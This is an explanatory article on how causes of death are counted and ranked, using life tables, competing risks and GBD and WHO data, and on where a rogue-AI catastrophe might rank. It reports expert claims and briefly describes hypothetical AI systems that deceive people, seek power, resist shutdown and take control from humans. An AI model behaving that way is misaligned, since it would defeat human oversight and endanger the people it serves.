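# The most likely causes of death for people alive today, and where rogue AI would rank

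## What it means to ask for the most likely cause of death

Some artificial intelligence researchers claim that AI is more likely to kill a young person living today than any single disease or accident. Death statistics alone cannot settle whether this is true, because they cover only past deaths, and there is no record of an AI system escaping human control and killing anyone. Ranking AI alongside heart disease or car crashes therefore requires a forecast as well as a count, and some agreement on what the ranking measures, over how many years and for whom.

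In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He was giving the Hinton Lectures, an annual series organised by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests, and co-created reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training AI models on people's judgements of their output. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months before the lectures, and had already given his reasons for concern in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, which could speed up progress enormously. He also worries that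 developers train their agents to collect as much reward as possible, which may lead the agents to undermine human control.

A year earlier, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, guessed in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* that a child born now is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the same magazine that the book's story of machines wiping out humanity was "crap". He said that nobody knows how to build such a machine, that robots take far longer to deploy than people imagine, and that there would be time to stop a hostile one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects more narrowly. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report on the Toronto lecture, Marcus had earlier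 said that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he saw no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

Much of this is disagreement about what AI will be able to do, but the speakers are also talking about different things. Christiano's claim is about how people will eventually die. Soares's comparison covers about the next eighteen years. Marcus was talking about human extinction, and he could be right about that even if AI killed a great many people.

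Christiano's sentence is also easy to mistake for a stronger claim. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, for example, reported the lecture under the line "AI will probably kill most of us". But the most likely cause of death only has to be more likely than each other cause separately. Suppose one cause has a 19% chance of killing somebody and nine others have a 9% chance each. The 19% cause is the most likely by a wide margin, but the person will probably die of something else.

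### Three questions with different answers

People who ask for the most likely cause of death may want to know what kills the most people this year, what a particular living person will most likely die of eventually, or what would most likely kill that person within a set period, such as the next 30 years.

Official rankings cover a single year. They mostly show how old people die, because old people die at much higher rates than young people. A 20-year-old who looks up the leading causes of death in her country is therefore reading mostly about people her grandparents' age.

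That list is a decent guide to how she will eventually die, since she will probably grow old herself. Orland starts from this point in *OpenAI board member worries an AI “takeover” of society*, his Ars Technica report on the lecture, where he says that, going by current American statistics, a person can reasonably expect to die of cancer or heart disease in the end. But the list is a poor guide to her next 30 years, because she will be only 50 when they are over, and people between 20 and 50 often die of different causes than people at 80.

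Even specialists can confuse what usually kills people at a given age with what will eventually kill people who are that age now. In *How Am I Going To Die?* (2026), Joseph Chamie, a former director of the United Nations Population Division, writes that the answer depends on factors including age, sex, country, income and habits. He then tells readers under 45 that in many countries their most likely cause of death is an accident. That describes people who die before 45, but most readers under 45 will live past that age and will more likely die of one of the diseases he lists for people over 65.

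The most likely cause of death depends on where people live as well as their age. Christiano was speaking about the people in a convention centre in Toronto, whose other dangers differ from those of a small child in Nigeria, where malaria is still among the main causes of death. A catastrophe that was equally deadly everywhere would therefore rank differently in the two places.

For a danger like AI, the choice of period can determine where it ranks. Christiano puts the danger of an AI takeover within the next three years, though he has not said that it ends there. Few young people die of anything in three years, so even a small risk from AI could rank high for them over that period. Over a whole life, the comparison includes everything that kills people in old age. A 2022 forum post that ranked AI among the dangers facing a man in his twenties used a period between the two, 30 years, which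 still leaves out the ages at which most people die. That is a reasonable choice, since many people care more about dying young than about which illness ends a long life. But a cause that ranks first over 30 years may rank much lower over a lifetime, so a ranking is incomplete without its period.

### Annual, cumulative and lifetime risk

Each of these questions has its own measure. *Annual risk* is the probability that a person alive at the start of a year dies of a given cause during that year. *Cumulative risk* is the probability of dying of a given cause within a stated number of years. *Lifetime risk* is the probability of eventually dying of a given cause.

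It is tempting to get from annual to cumulative risk by adding up the years. That overstates the answer, because only people who have survived so far can die next year. The correct method multiplies the chances of surviving each year and subtracts the product from one. If *q*₁ is the probability of dying in year 1, *q*₂ the probability of dying in year 2 for somebody who has reached it, and so on, then

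cumulative risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × … × (1 − *q*ₙ)

If a hypothetical danger killed 1% of the survivors every year for 30 years, the chance of surviving one year would be 0.99, and the chance of surviving all 30 would be 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The cumulative risk would therefore be about 26%, while adding the yearly risks would give 30%. Real yearly risks change with age, and demographers take them from a *life table*, which lists the probability of dying at each age.

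One minus the probability of survival equals the risk of an event only when no other event can happen first, as Columbia Public Health's *Competing Risk Analysis* explains. When there are several causes of death, each needs its own calculation. A person dies only once, so each cause removes people whom another might have killed later. Epidemiologists call this the problem of *competing risks*. *An introduction to competing risks in epidemiology* describes such risks as mutually exclusive events, where one occurring changes the probability of the others, and warns that ignoring them can bias estimates.

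In the invented example, a danger kills 1% of survivors each year, or about 26% of the original group over 30 years. If a disease kills another 4% of survivors each year, 95% of people survive each year instead of 99%. Over 30 years, the danger then kills about 16% of the original group and the disease about 63%, leaving about 21% alive. The danger still kills 1% of survivors each year, but its total falls because many of the people it would have killed die of the disease first.

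If the same example continues until everyone has died, the danger causes 20% of the deaths and the disease causes 80%. Lifetime risks always add up to 100%, because everybody dies of something. Over a fixed period they add up to less, and the remainder is the chance of surviving the period.

So adding a new cause of death to a list of lifetime risks lowers the others, by an amount that depends on when the new cause strikes. An AI catastrophe five years from now would kill some people now aged 20 who would otherwise have died of heart disease in the second half of the century, so the lifetime risk of heart disease for people of that age would fall. A 90-year-old woman, however, may well die of heart disease before any such catastrophe happens. The same forecast about AI therefore gives a higher lifetime risk for the young than for the old. The risk is also lower the later the catastrophe comes,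 because fewer of the people alive today will still be living.

### Which AI outcomes involve dying

The arithmetic needs a probability of death, and much of the debate about AI concerns events that are not quite that.

*Rogue AI* here means an AI system that acts on goals its makers and users did not intend and that people cannot correct or stop. Center for AI Safety's *AI risk* lists some ways this could happen: a system might pursue a flawed objective, drift from its original goals, seek power, deceive people or resist shutdown. Such systems remain a forecast. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

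If a terrorist uses an obedient AI model to design a virus, any deaths count under engineered pandemics rather than rogue AI, because the model does what its user wants. Christiano's phrase "AI accident" fits rogue AI better than it fits this kind of misuse, since an accident is unintended. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* included nuclear war and malicious use of AI in a list of 17 threats to health, along with smoking, air pollution and high blood pressure.

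An *AI takeover* is rogue AI gaining lasting control over humanity, whether or not people die. In the lecture that Wells reported, Christiano described AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in charge on Earth as humans are today. Anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon after it if the survivors could not keep their environment habitable. He said people might live through it, but that a takeover would still more or less end human self-determination.

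AI could take over completely without causing any deaths. For example, AI systems could come to run the armies, power stations and factories and ignore every human instruction, but leave people with enough food and working hospitals. No election or court could remove them, but people would go on having children, growing old and dying of strokes and cancer.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the possibility that AI takes over but keeps people alive as a distraction. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* web page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, because a machine smarter than people would use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own. Readers who accept this can treat the probability of a takeover as the probability of death with little loss of accuracy. In his statement on joining the board, Christiano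 expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment methods, but he says only that most people *could* die. Readers who hold his view must also estimate the share of people who would die in a takeover.

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Extinction is one example, and the takeover in which hospitals keep working and everybody survives is probably another. A probability of existential catastrophe is therefore not a probability of death, though people often read it as one.

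A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Writers often set the threshold at 10%, which today would mean about 800 million deaths, but definitions vary widely. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered a survey of experts that counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is one person in 8,000, and a financial loss may not kill anyone. A forecast of "catastrophe" in that sense is therefore of very little use for estimating whether a given person will die in it.

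An event that falls well short of extinction can still be a serious danger to each person alive. Suppose a pandemic kills one person in four, and the survivors rebuild within a few decades. Humanity's long-term prospects might be unharmed. But a person with no special protection would have had a 25% chance of dying, so for that person the pandemic is as dangerous as an extinction event one quarter as likely. Marcus's doubts about extinction, even if they are sound, therefore do not refute Christiano's claim about the people in the room, because AI could be the most likely cause of their deaths in a world where billions of other people survive.

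Finally, the question covers only people alive today, not those yet to be born. Arguments for taking AI risk seriously often appeal to how much would be lost if future generations never existed. Philosophers disagree about how much weight possible people deserve, but a ranking of what is likely to kill the living does not depend on the answer. The ranking also barely distinguishes an event that kills everyone from one that kills 99% of people, although the second would leave some 80 million survivors who could have descendants.

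## How ordinary causes of death are counted and ranked

Any comparison of AI with heart disease relies on a figure for heart disease that is itself partly a forecast. Countries register some deaths with a cause given by a doctor. For most of the others, statisticians infer the likely cause from interviews, surveys and the records of similar places.

### From the death certificate to a code

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with diabetes has a stroke that leaves her unable to swallow properly. Food gets into her lungs and she develops pneumonia, which leads to fatal sepsis. On the standard international death certificate, the doctor starts with the direct cause of death and works backwards: sepsis, due to pneumonia, due to a stroke. In a separate part of the form, the doctor lists conditions that contributed to the death but weren't part of this chain, such as her diabetes.

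Official rankings count her death once, under the *underlying cause*, which is the disease or injury that started the chain, in this case the stroke. A trained coder or a computer program checks that the doctor's sequence makes medical sense. If it doesn't, perhaps because the doctor filled in the lines in the wrong order, the coder or program follows international rules to choose the underlying cause. That cause then gets a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO collects data on the coded deaths from national authorities.

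When someone dies of an injury, the underlying cause is the event that led to the injury rather than the wound itself. If a car hits a cyclist and he dies of a fractured skull, his death counts as a road death. But if an AI system released a lethal virus, the victims' death certificates would probably name an infection, and AI would not appear in the ranking unless statisticians counted those deaths separately.

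Choosing one cause is hardest for old people, who often have several serious diseases. If a woman with advanced dementia dies after a stroke, one doctor might start the chain of causes with the stroke and another with the dementia. Both could defend their choice, but the death would be counted under stroke, the world's second-largest cause, in the first case and under dementia, the fifth-largest, in the second.

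### Vague certificates and missing ones

Suppose the doctor had written only "sepsis". Something must have caused the sepsis, but the certificate wouldn't show what. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led from the University of Washington, call such entries *garbage codes*. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) defines them as codes that are unspecific or implausible, or that name an intermediate step instead of the underlying cause. The researchers reassign these deaths to more likely causes. For example, if a tenth of well-documented sepsis deaths among women of her age began with a stroke, they might assign a tenth of the vague ones to stroke.

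They reject a source if more than half of its deaths in a given place and year have the worst kinds of garbage code, or if it covers less than half of the deaths there. In the latest round, they excluded 283 country-years (one country's records for one year) of data for these reasons.

Sources that pass may still miss many deaths, so the researchers separately estimate the total number of deaths for each age group and sex, then multiply it by each cause's share of the recorded deaths. If a country recorded causes for 60,000 of an estimated 100,000 deaths in some group, and 15% of the recorded deaths were from strokes, they would estimate 15,000 stroke deaths. This assumes that the unrecorded deaths have the same mix of causes as the recorded ones. But people who die at home in a remote village may well die of different causes than people of the same age who die in a city hospital.

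When no doctor has certified a death, researchers can use a *verbal autopsy*, in which an interviewer asks relatives what happened in the person's last days or weeks. A daughter might remember that one side of her mother's face drooped, that her arm went limp, and that she later had a cough and a fever. Doctors or a computer program then infer the most likely cause. The method works well for drownings and road crashes, which families can easily describe, but less well for diseases with similar symptoms.

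Of an estimated 61 million deaths in 2023, countries reported a cause for about 21 million, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026). About 15 million of those had a detailed ICD code, and only about 12 million, a fifth of all deaths, had a code specific enough to be meaningful. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) adds that nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death, and that only 18% report deaths within a year.

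The gaps are worst in many low-income countries, so the figures are often least reliable for the diseases that mainly kill people there. The GBD estimate for malaria, for example, is 9.6 deaths per 100,000 people, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 3.7 to 17.9.

### How CODEm fills the gaps

Where records are poor or missing, the GBD researchers estimate deaths mostly with the Cause of Death Ensemble model (CODEm), which covers 214 of the study's 292 causes. They use other methods for causes with very little data, unusual patterns of disease, or changes in how countries report them.

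For a cause such as stroke, CODEm starts with the usable death records and a set of *covariates*, factors that might help predict the death rate, such as blood pressure, smoking and income. It then fits many models that differ in statistical form and in the covariates they include.

CODEm tests the models *out of sample*. It holds back part of the data, fits each model to the rest, and checks how well the model predicts the part held back. This resembles the real task of estimating death rates in places with no records. Choosing the model that best fits the known data would be a mistake, because a complicated model can match that data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a country not included in it.

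Finally, CODEm combines the models into an *ensemble*, giving more weight to those that predicted better in the tests. Suppose two models did about equally well, and they predict 90 and 110 stroke deaths per 100,000 people in a country without records. The combined estimate would be around 100, and the disagreement would add to its uncertainty. A third model that did badly would have little influence.

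However, researchers can only hold back data that exist. If countries without death records differ from countries with them in ways that the covariates miss, all the models could be wrong in the same direction and still pass the test.

### Two rankings of the world's deaths

The two main global rankings come from WHO and the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study. WHO's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) ranks causes by the number of people they killed in 2023. The main ranking in the GBD paper instead uses death rates adjusted for age.

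| Cause | WHO rank | Deaths, millions | GBD rank | Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1 | 9.5 | 1 | 99.8 (89.9–108.4) |
| Stroke | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 75.9 (67.8–83.5) |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 38.4 (33.2–45.8) |
| Lower respiratory infections | 4 | 2.7 | 4 | 31.6 (28.3–35.3) |
| Neonatal disorders | – | – | 5 | 26.7 (24.7–28.6) |
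| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 5 | 2.1 | 6 | 25.9 (6.4–62.7) |
| Diabetes | 6 | 2.0 | 8 | 22.1 (18.7–25.5) |
| Lung cancer | 7 | 1.8 | 7 | 22.2 (20.2–24.1) |
| Kidney disease | 9 | – | 9 | 17.2 (15.1–19.2) |

Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, includes most heart attacks. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is lasting lung damage, often from smoking or polluted air, and lower respiratory infections are mainly pneumonia. WHO's ten leading causes accounted for 33 million deaths, or 54% of all deaths. The seven with counts in the table accounted for 28.5 million, and the other three, including kidney disease, for about 4.5 million.

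The WHO and GBD rankings agree on the first four places, and their estimated totals are close, at 61 million and 60.0 million deaths. This agreement is only limited confirmation, since both rely on many of the same national records.

Some of the differences come from how the two organisations group causes. GBD ranks *neonatal disorders*, a group of conditions that kill newborn babies, fifth. WHO ranks complications of preterm birth separately, and they fall outside its top ten.

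Other differences come from the adjustment for age. To calculate an age-standardised rate, researchers average the death rates at each age using a fixed set of population shares. Population growth and ageing therefore raise the number of deaths but not this rate. GBD estimates that between 2000 and 2023, annual deaths from all causes rose by 18% while the age-standardised death rate fell by 30%. Similarly, WHO estimates that heart disease killed 3 million more people in 2023 than in 2000, but GBD finds that its age-standardised rate has fallen by more than a third since 1990. Heart disease deaths have risen largely because there are more old people, while the risk at a given age has generally fallen.

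COVID-19, which topped both rankings in 2021, came fourteenth for WHO in 2023 and twentieth for GBD, again on different measures.

### How grouping changes the order

Both rankings split cancer by organ, so lung cancer appears near the top and breast, stomach, bowel and other cancers appear further down. By GBD estimates, all cancers together killed 10.4 million people in 2023. Their age-standardised rate was 115.6 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate for ischaemic heart disease. Counting cancer as a single cause would therefore put it ahead of heart disease as the world's leading cause of death.

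But anyone who merges the cancers should probably merge diseases of the heart and blood vessels too. Ischaemic heart disease and stroke alone have a combined death rate of about 176 per 100,000, which puts them ahead of cancer again. GBD's broadest level has three categories. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, killed about 45 million people in 2023. Infections, nutritional conditions, and conditions of pregnancy and birth together killed 10.3 million, and injuries killed 4.9 million.

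There is no single correct way to group causes of death. A surgeon may care which organ a cancer started in, while someone wondering how she will die may just think of it as cancer. The claim that AI is more likely to kill someone than any other single cause is easier to defend if the list splits cancer into dozens of causes. AI would also rank higher if the list counted all deaths involving AI together than if it separated rogue AI from deliberate misuse.

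### Deaths, years of life and dying before 70

A ranking by deaths counts the death of a newborn and the death of a 95-year-old equally. *Years of life lost* weights each death by the person's remaining life expectancy, which GBD calculates from the lowest death rates found in any country at each age. Neonatal disorders rank first on this measure, at about 146 million years lost in 2023, because each baby who dies loses almost a whole lifetime.

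Ranking by years of life lost can also reverse the order of two causes that kill similar numbers. Falls killed about 857,000 people in 2023 and suicide about 767,000. But many people who die from falls are old, so falls accounted for 21 million years of life lost and suicide for 34 million. Injuries as a whole caused 8% of deaths and 12% of the years lost. Compared with the diseases of old age, a catastrophe that killed people of all ages alike would also rank higher by years lost than by deaths.

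Disability-adjusted life-years also count the time people spend in poor health. Diabetes kills far fewer people than chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) ranks it third among noncommunicable diseases on this measure, behind ischaemic heart disease and stroke. The measure is useful for planning health services, but its rankings no longer reflect only what kills people.

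A third measure, the probability of dying of a given cause before age 70, is closer to an individual's risk. It is the probability of dying of any cause in that age range multiplied by the share of those deaths due to the given cause. At 2023 death rates, 34.2% of males would die before 70, about an eighth of them from ischaemic heart disease, so a male's probability of dying of that disease before 70 is about 4.3%.

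For males worldwide, stroke comes next at 2.8%, followed by neonatal disorders at 1.9% and road injuries at 1.8%. Road injuries are eleventh in the age-standardised ranking but fourth here because they kill many men well before 70. For females, the probability of dying before 70 is lower, at 23.9% from all causes and 0.6% from road injuries.

These probabilities start from birth. A 20-year-old man has already survived the risks to newborns, so neonatal disorders should not be on his list.

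### Age and country

Road crashes are the leading cause of death worldwide among people in their late teens and twenties. Suicide, violence and tuberculosis also rank high, as do complications of pregnancy and childbirth for women. In the GBD estimates, the average age at death from road crashes is 41 for men and 42 for women, compared with 71 and 77 for ischaemic heart disease and just under 30 for maternal disorders.

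The pattern varies from place to place. In the United States and Canada, which GBD groups as high-income North America, the death rate from noncommunicable diseases among men aged 25 to 29 more than doubled between 2000 and 2023. GBD counts drug use disorders as noncommunicable diseases, along with conditions such as heart disease, and the researchers attribute increases like this mainly to drugs.

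The ranking for the whole population varies with a country's income. WHO reports that lower respiratory infections are the leading cause of death in low-income countries, where seven of the top ten causes are communicable diseases or conditions of pregnancy, birth and nutrition. Diarrhoeal diseases rank fifth, and malaria, tuberculosis and HIV are all in the top ten. In high-income countries, nine of the top ten causes are noncommunicable. The top three include ischaemic heart disease, stroke and dementia, and lung cancer is fourth.

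Lower-middle-income countries fall in between. Heart disease, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease are now their top three causes of death, but tuberculosis, diarrhoeal diseases and road injuries remain in the top ten.

These differences partly reflect the ages of the populations. In sub-Saharan Africa, the average age at death in 2023 was 38 for females and 36 for males, compared with 81 and 75 in the high-income region. The African averages are low partly because they include many deaths in early childhood and because the population is young, so there are fewer old people to die. They do not mean that a 30-year-old in Nairobi should expect to die before 40.

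### What the uncertainty intervals cover

The GBD researchers calculate each estimate 250 times, using values that vary with the uncertainty in their data and models. The 95% uncertainty interval is the range left after they drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of results.

These intervals help show which parts of the order are secure. Ischaemic heart disease has a clear lead over stroke because the bottom of its range is above the top of stroke's. The order of lung cancer and diabetes could almost as easily be reversed, because their estimates differ by 0.1 deaths per 100,000 and their ranges overlap almost completely.

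Dementia has the most uncertain death toll of the leading causes. If the other estimates stayed the same, it would rank third in the world at the top of its range and fall out of the top twenty at the bottom. Some of this uncertainty probably exists because it is hard to decide whether to count someone with dementia who dies of pneumonia as a dementia death. More death certificates would help only if doctors also agreed on how to fill them in.

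The intervals do not account for how a ranking could change if causes were grouped differently or if a death could have more than one underlying cause. They can also miss errors shared by all the models, such as a wrong assumption about people whose deaths nobody recorded. Each new round of the GBD study recalculates every year back to 1990 and replaces the earlier estimates, so the figures for past years can change.

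These intervals also describe only the year of the estimate. An interval for heart disease deaths in 2023 does not account for the chance that new drugs will halve the death rate by 2060, when many people now in their twenties will be nearing the ages at which heart disease usually kills.

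## What people alive today can expect to die of

A 20-year-old American has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying before turning 21, and more than a 1 in 5 chance of eventually dying of heart disease. Both figures come from death rates in a single recent year. The first is the death rate at age 20, while the second combines the rates at that age and every later one.

### From death rates to a personal risk

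The calculation starts with a life table, which gives the probability of dying at each year of age and the number of people out of 100,000 births who would survive to that age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), estimates that at 2024 death rates, 98,950 would reach 20, 78,082 would reach 70 and 43,776 would reach 85. Dividing the number who reach a later age by the number who reach an earlier one gives the chance of surviving from the earlier age to the later. A 20-year-old's chance of reaching 85, for example, is 43,776 ÷ 98,950, or 44%.

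To find the risk from one cause, demographers extend this to a life table with several causes, which they call a *multiple-decrement* table. For someone now aged *a*, the risk of dying of a given cause within *n* years is

risk = Σ *S*ₓ × *q*ₓ × *f*ₓ, summed over every age *x* from *a* to *a* + *n* − 1

Here *S*ₓ is the chance that the person is still alive at age *x*, *q*ₓ is the chance that someone that age dies within the year, and *f*ₓ is the fraction of deaths at that age due to the cause. For a lifetime risk, the sum runs to the last age in the table.

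Take a 70-year-old's risk of dying of heart disease. NCHS counted 3,072,039 American deaths in 2024, of which 683,037, or 22.2%, were from heart disease. The real share varies with age, but applying 22.2% throughout is a fair approximation after 70, and 78% of Americans live that long. Four rows of the calculation look like this:

| Age | Chance that the 70-year-old reaches it | Chance of dying within the year at that age | Chance that the 70-year-old dies at that age | Of which heart disease |
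|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.40% |
| 80 | 75.6% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 0.78% |
| 90 | 33.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% | 1.01% |
| 99 | 3.9% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.27% |

Almost a third of 99-year-olds die within a year, but so few people reach 99 that this adds little to a 70-year-old's total. Adding up the last column for ages 70 to 79 gives a ten-year risk of 5.4%. Adding it up for every age gives 22%, the same share used as the input.

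The calculation is simpler for a cause that kills people at about the same rate at every age. The risk over a period is then the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years a person can expect to live during that period. Road crashes come fairly close to this among adults. They kill about 12.5 Americans per 100,000 each year, and a 20-year-old can expect to live another 59.7 years, so the lifetime risk at 20 is about 0.75%, or 1 in 130.

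### The National Safety Council's shortcut

The best-known American figures for lifetime risk come from the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that works to prevent accidents. For 2024, it put the lifetime odds of dying from heart disease at 1 in 6, cancer at 1 in 7, stroke at 1 in 26, suicide at 1 in 88 and a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 101.

The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* calculates these odds without a life table. It divides the US population by the year's deaths from a cause, then divides the result by life expectancy at birth. For heart disease, 340,110,989 people divided by 683,037 deaths gives odds of 1 in 498 for the year. Dividing by 79.0 years gives 1 in 6.3, which the Council rounds to 1 in 6.

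Applying the method to all deaths together shows that it can underestimate lifetime risk. About 1 American in 111 died in 2024, and dividing 111 by a life expectancy of 79 years gives lifetime odds of dying of 1 in 1.4, or 71%, when the true figure is 100%.

The method is inaccurate because it assumes that the population has the same mix of ages as the life table. If it did, 1 person in 79 would die each year. The real population is younger, so fewer people die each year, and the difference is largest for the diseases of old age. Heart disease caused 22% of deaths in 2024 and cancer 20%. Since everybody dies of something, the lifetime odds are probably nearer 1 in 4.5 for heart disease and 1 in 5 for cancer.

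But shares of deaths overstate the lifetime risk from causes that kill many young people. Road crashes caused about 1.4% of American deaths in 2024, or 1 in 72, but that share is inflated because the country has relatively few old people dying of other things. The Council's 1 in 101 is probably the better estimate for crashes.

The Council's figures are also for a newborn. Someone who has reached 70 has only about 16 years left, and their odds of dying in a crash are roughly 1 in 500. The Council warns that its odds are averages and a person's risk depends on things like work, driving and where they live. Some rows of its table also overlap, so readers can't add them together. Gun suicides, for example, appear under both suicide and guns.

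### Risks at 20, 40 and 70

The table below gives the chance of dying from any cause, from the 2024 life table, and the approximate risk from the leading cause or causes. "Accidents" includes accidental drug overdoses.

| Age now | | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | Rest of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All causes | 0.15% | 0.93% | 5.2% | 100% |
| | Leading cause | Accidents, 0.07% | Accidents, 0.4% | Accidents, 1.3% or more | Heart disease, 22% |
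| 40 | All causes | 0.45% | 2.8% | 19.0% | 100% |
| | Leading cause | Accidents, 0.1% | Accidents, cancer and heart disease, about 0.5% each | Cancer and heart disease, about 4% each | Heart disease, 22% |
| 70 | All causes | 3.7% | 24.4% | 97.3% | 100% |
| | Leading cause | Heart disease and cancer, about 0.8% each | Heart disease and cancer, about 5% each | Heart disease, 22% | Heart disease, 22% |

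The all-cause figures are exact for 2024, but the others are rougher. Those for heart disease and cancer are based on each disease's share of all deaths in 2024. Because cancer tends to kill people somewhat earlier, this probably understates a 40-year-old's risk of dying from cancer over 30 years and overstates the risk from heart disease.

The accident figures for ages 20 and 40 use the average rate for the whole population, about 44 deaths per 100,000 people a year, excluding falls, which mostly kill old people. The average includes children, who rarely die of overdoses, so the true risk for people in their thirties and forties is probably higher. For the 20-year-old's two-year risk, the table assumes that accidents cause the same share of deaths as they do over ten years.

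No single cause of death clearly leads over a 40-year-old's next decade, because the ranking changes partway through. Campbell's *2024 U.S. Top Causes of Death by Age Group, Preliminary* reports that the accidental death rate is about the same at 45–54 as at 35–44, but accidents rank lower in the older group because cancer and heart disease have overtaken them.

Splitting accidents into separate causes makes it easier for a new danger to rank first, just as splitting cancer does. NCHS counts accidents as one cause. Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025) explain in *Deaths* that the official NCHS ranking draws on 52 causes that can't overlap, so motor-vehicle crashes aren't ranked separately. They would have come 13th in 2023 if they had been. Using the Council's rates, a 20-year-old's risk of dying over ten years is about 0.15% from accidental opioid overdoses, 0.14% from suicide and 0.12%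 from road crashes. A new danger with a risk of 0.2% could therefore rank first on a list that splits up accidents, but it would need a risk of more than 0.4% if accidents count as a single cause.

If a new danger had a 1% chance of killing each person alive within ten years, regardless of age, a 20-year-old would be more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined (0.93%). A 70-year-old would still be about five times as likely to die of heart disease as from the new danger.

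National averages also hide big differences between people of the same age. At 2024 rates, a 20-year-old man has a 6.9% chance of dying before 50, and a 20-year-old woman 3.6%. For both sexes combined, the figure is 2.0% among non-Hispanic Asian Americans and 15.6% among non-Hispanic American Indians and Alaska Natives, almost eight times as high. A new danger with a 3% chance of killing each person over those 30 years would be a greater risk than all other causes combined for the Asian Americans, but only about a fifth as great as all other causes combined for the American Indians and Alaska Natives.

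### Period and cohort tables

These are *period* tables, which apply one year's death rates at every age to a single hypothetical person from birth to death. Nobody will actually face those rates throughout their life. A 20-year-old today will turn 70 in the 2070s, but the tables use the death rates of people who were 70 in 2024.

A *cohort* table follows real people born in the same year. It would answer the question directly, but nobody can complete one until everyone in the group has died. Arias and colleagues give the example of people born in 1970, whose later deaths demographers would have to project. For people who are 20 now, they would have to project nearly the whole table.

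The difference is small over short periods and large over a lifetime. If death rates at every age fell by 1% a year from now on, a 20-year-old's risk of dying within ten years would drop only from 0.93% to about 0.89%. But their chance of reaching 85 would rise from 44% to about 62%, because by then the rates would have been falling for decades. More people would then die in their late eighties and nineties, and the most common causes of death at those ages would account for a larger share of all deaths.

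Death rates do not always fall, however. US life expectancy dropped between 2019 and 2021, mainly because of COVID-19, then rose in each of the next three years, reaching 79.0 in 2024. NCHS found that death rates fell between 2023 and 2024 in every age group above infancy except 5 to 14. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives the NCHS provisional total for 2025 as 3,094,593 deaths, less than 1% above the 2024 figure.

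Period tables handle rare disasters especially badly. A table for 2021 treats that year's pandemic as though it would happen again every year of a person's life. By 2024, COVID-19 had fallen to fifteenth place among causes of death in the United States, with 31,426 deaths, according to Campbell's *2024 U.S. Top Causes of Death by Age Group, Finalized Data*. The 2024 table's rates are a good baseline for ordinary causes, but they implicitly assign zero risk to nuclear war, a future pandemic on the scale of 2021's, and any other disaster that didn't happen that year.

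### How many people will have died by 2050

Answering the same question for the whole world requires a population projection. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) reports that the UN projects growth of about 1.4 billion people between 2025 and 2050.

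Deaths equal births minus population growth. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* projects 130 to 140 million births a year over the coming decades, or roughly 3.3 to 3.5 billion in 25 years. Subtracting population growth over that period leaves about 1.9 to 2.1 billion deaths.

Not all of those will be people alive today, because some have already died since 2025 and others haven't been born yet. If about 3% of the children born during the period die before 2050, that removes around 100 million deaths from the total. Allowing for both groups, about 1.7 to 1.9 billion of the people now alive, or between a fifth and a quarter, will have died by 2050. The others, including most people now in their twenties, will still be at risk from anything that happens after 2050.

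This projection covers ordinary mortality. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity in the 2030s would cause nearly half as many deaths within a few years as the projection shows by 2050 among people alive today.

### How ageing shifts the list

People are also dying later. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* puts the average age at death worldwide at 46.8 years in 1990 and 63.4 years in 2023. The United Nations expects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will happen at age 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995.

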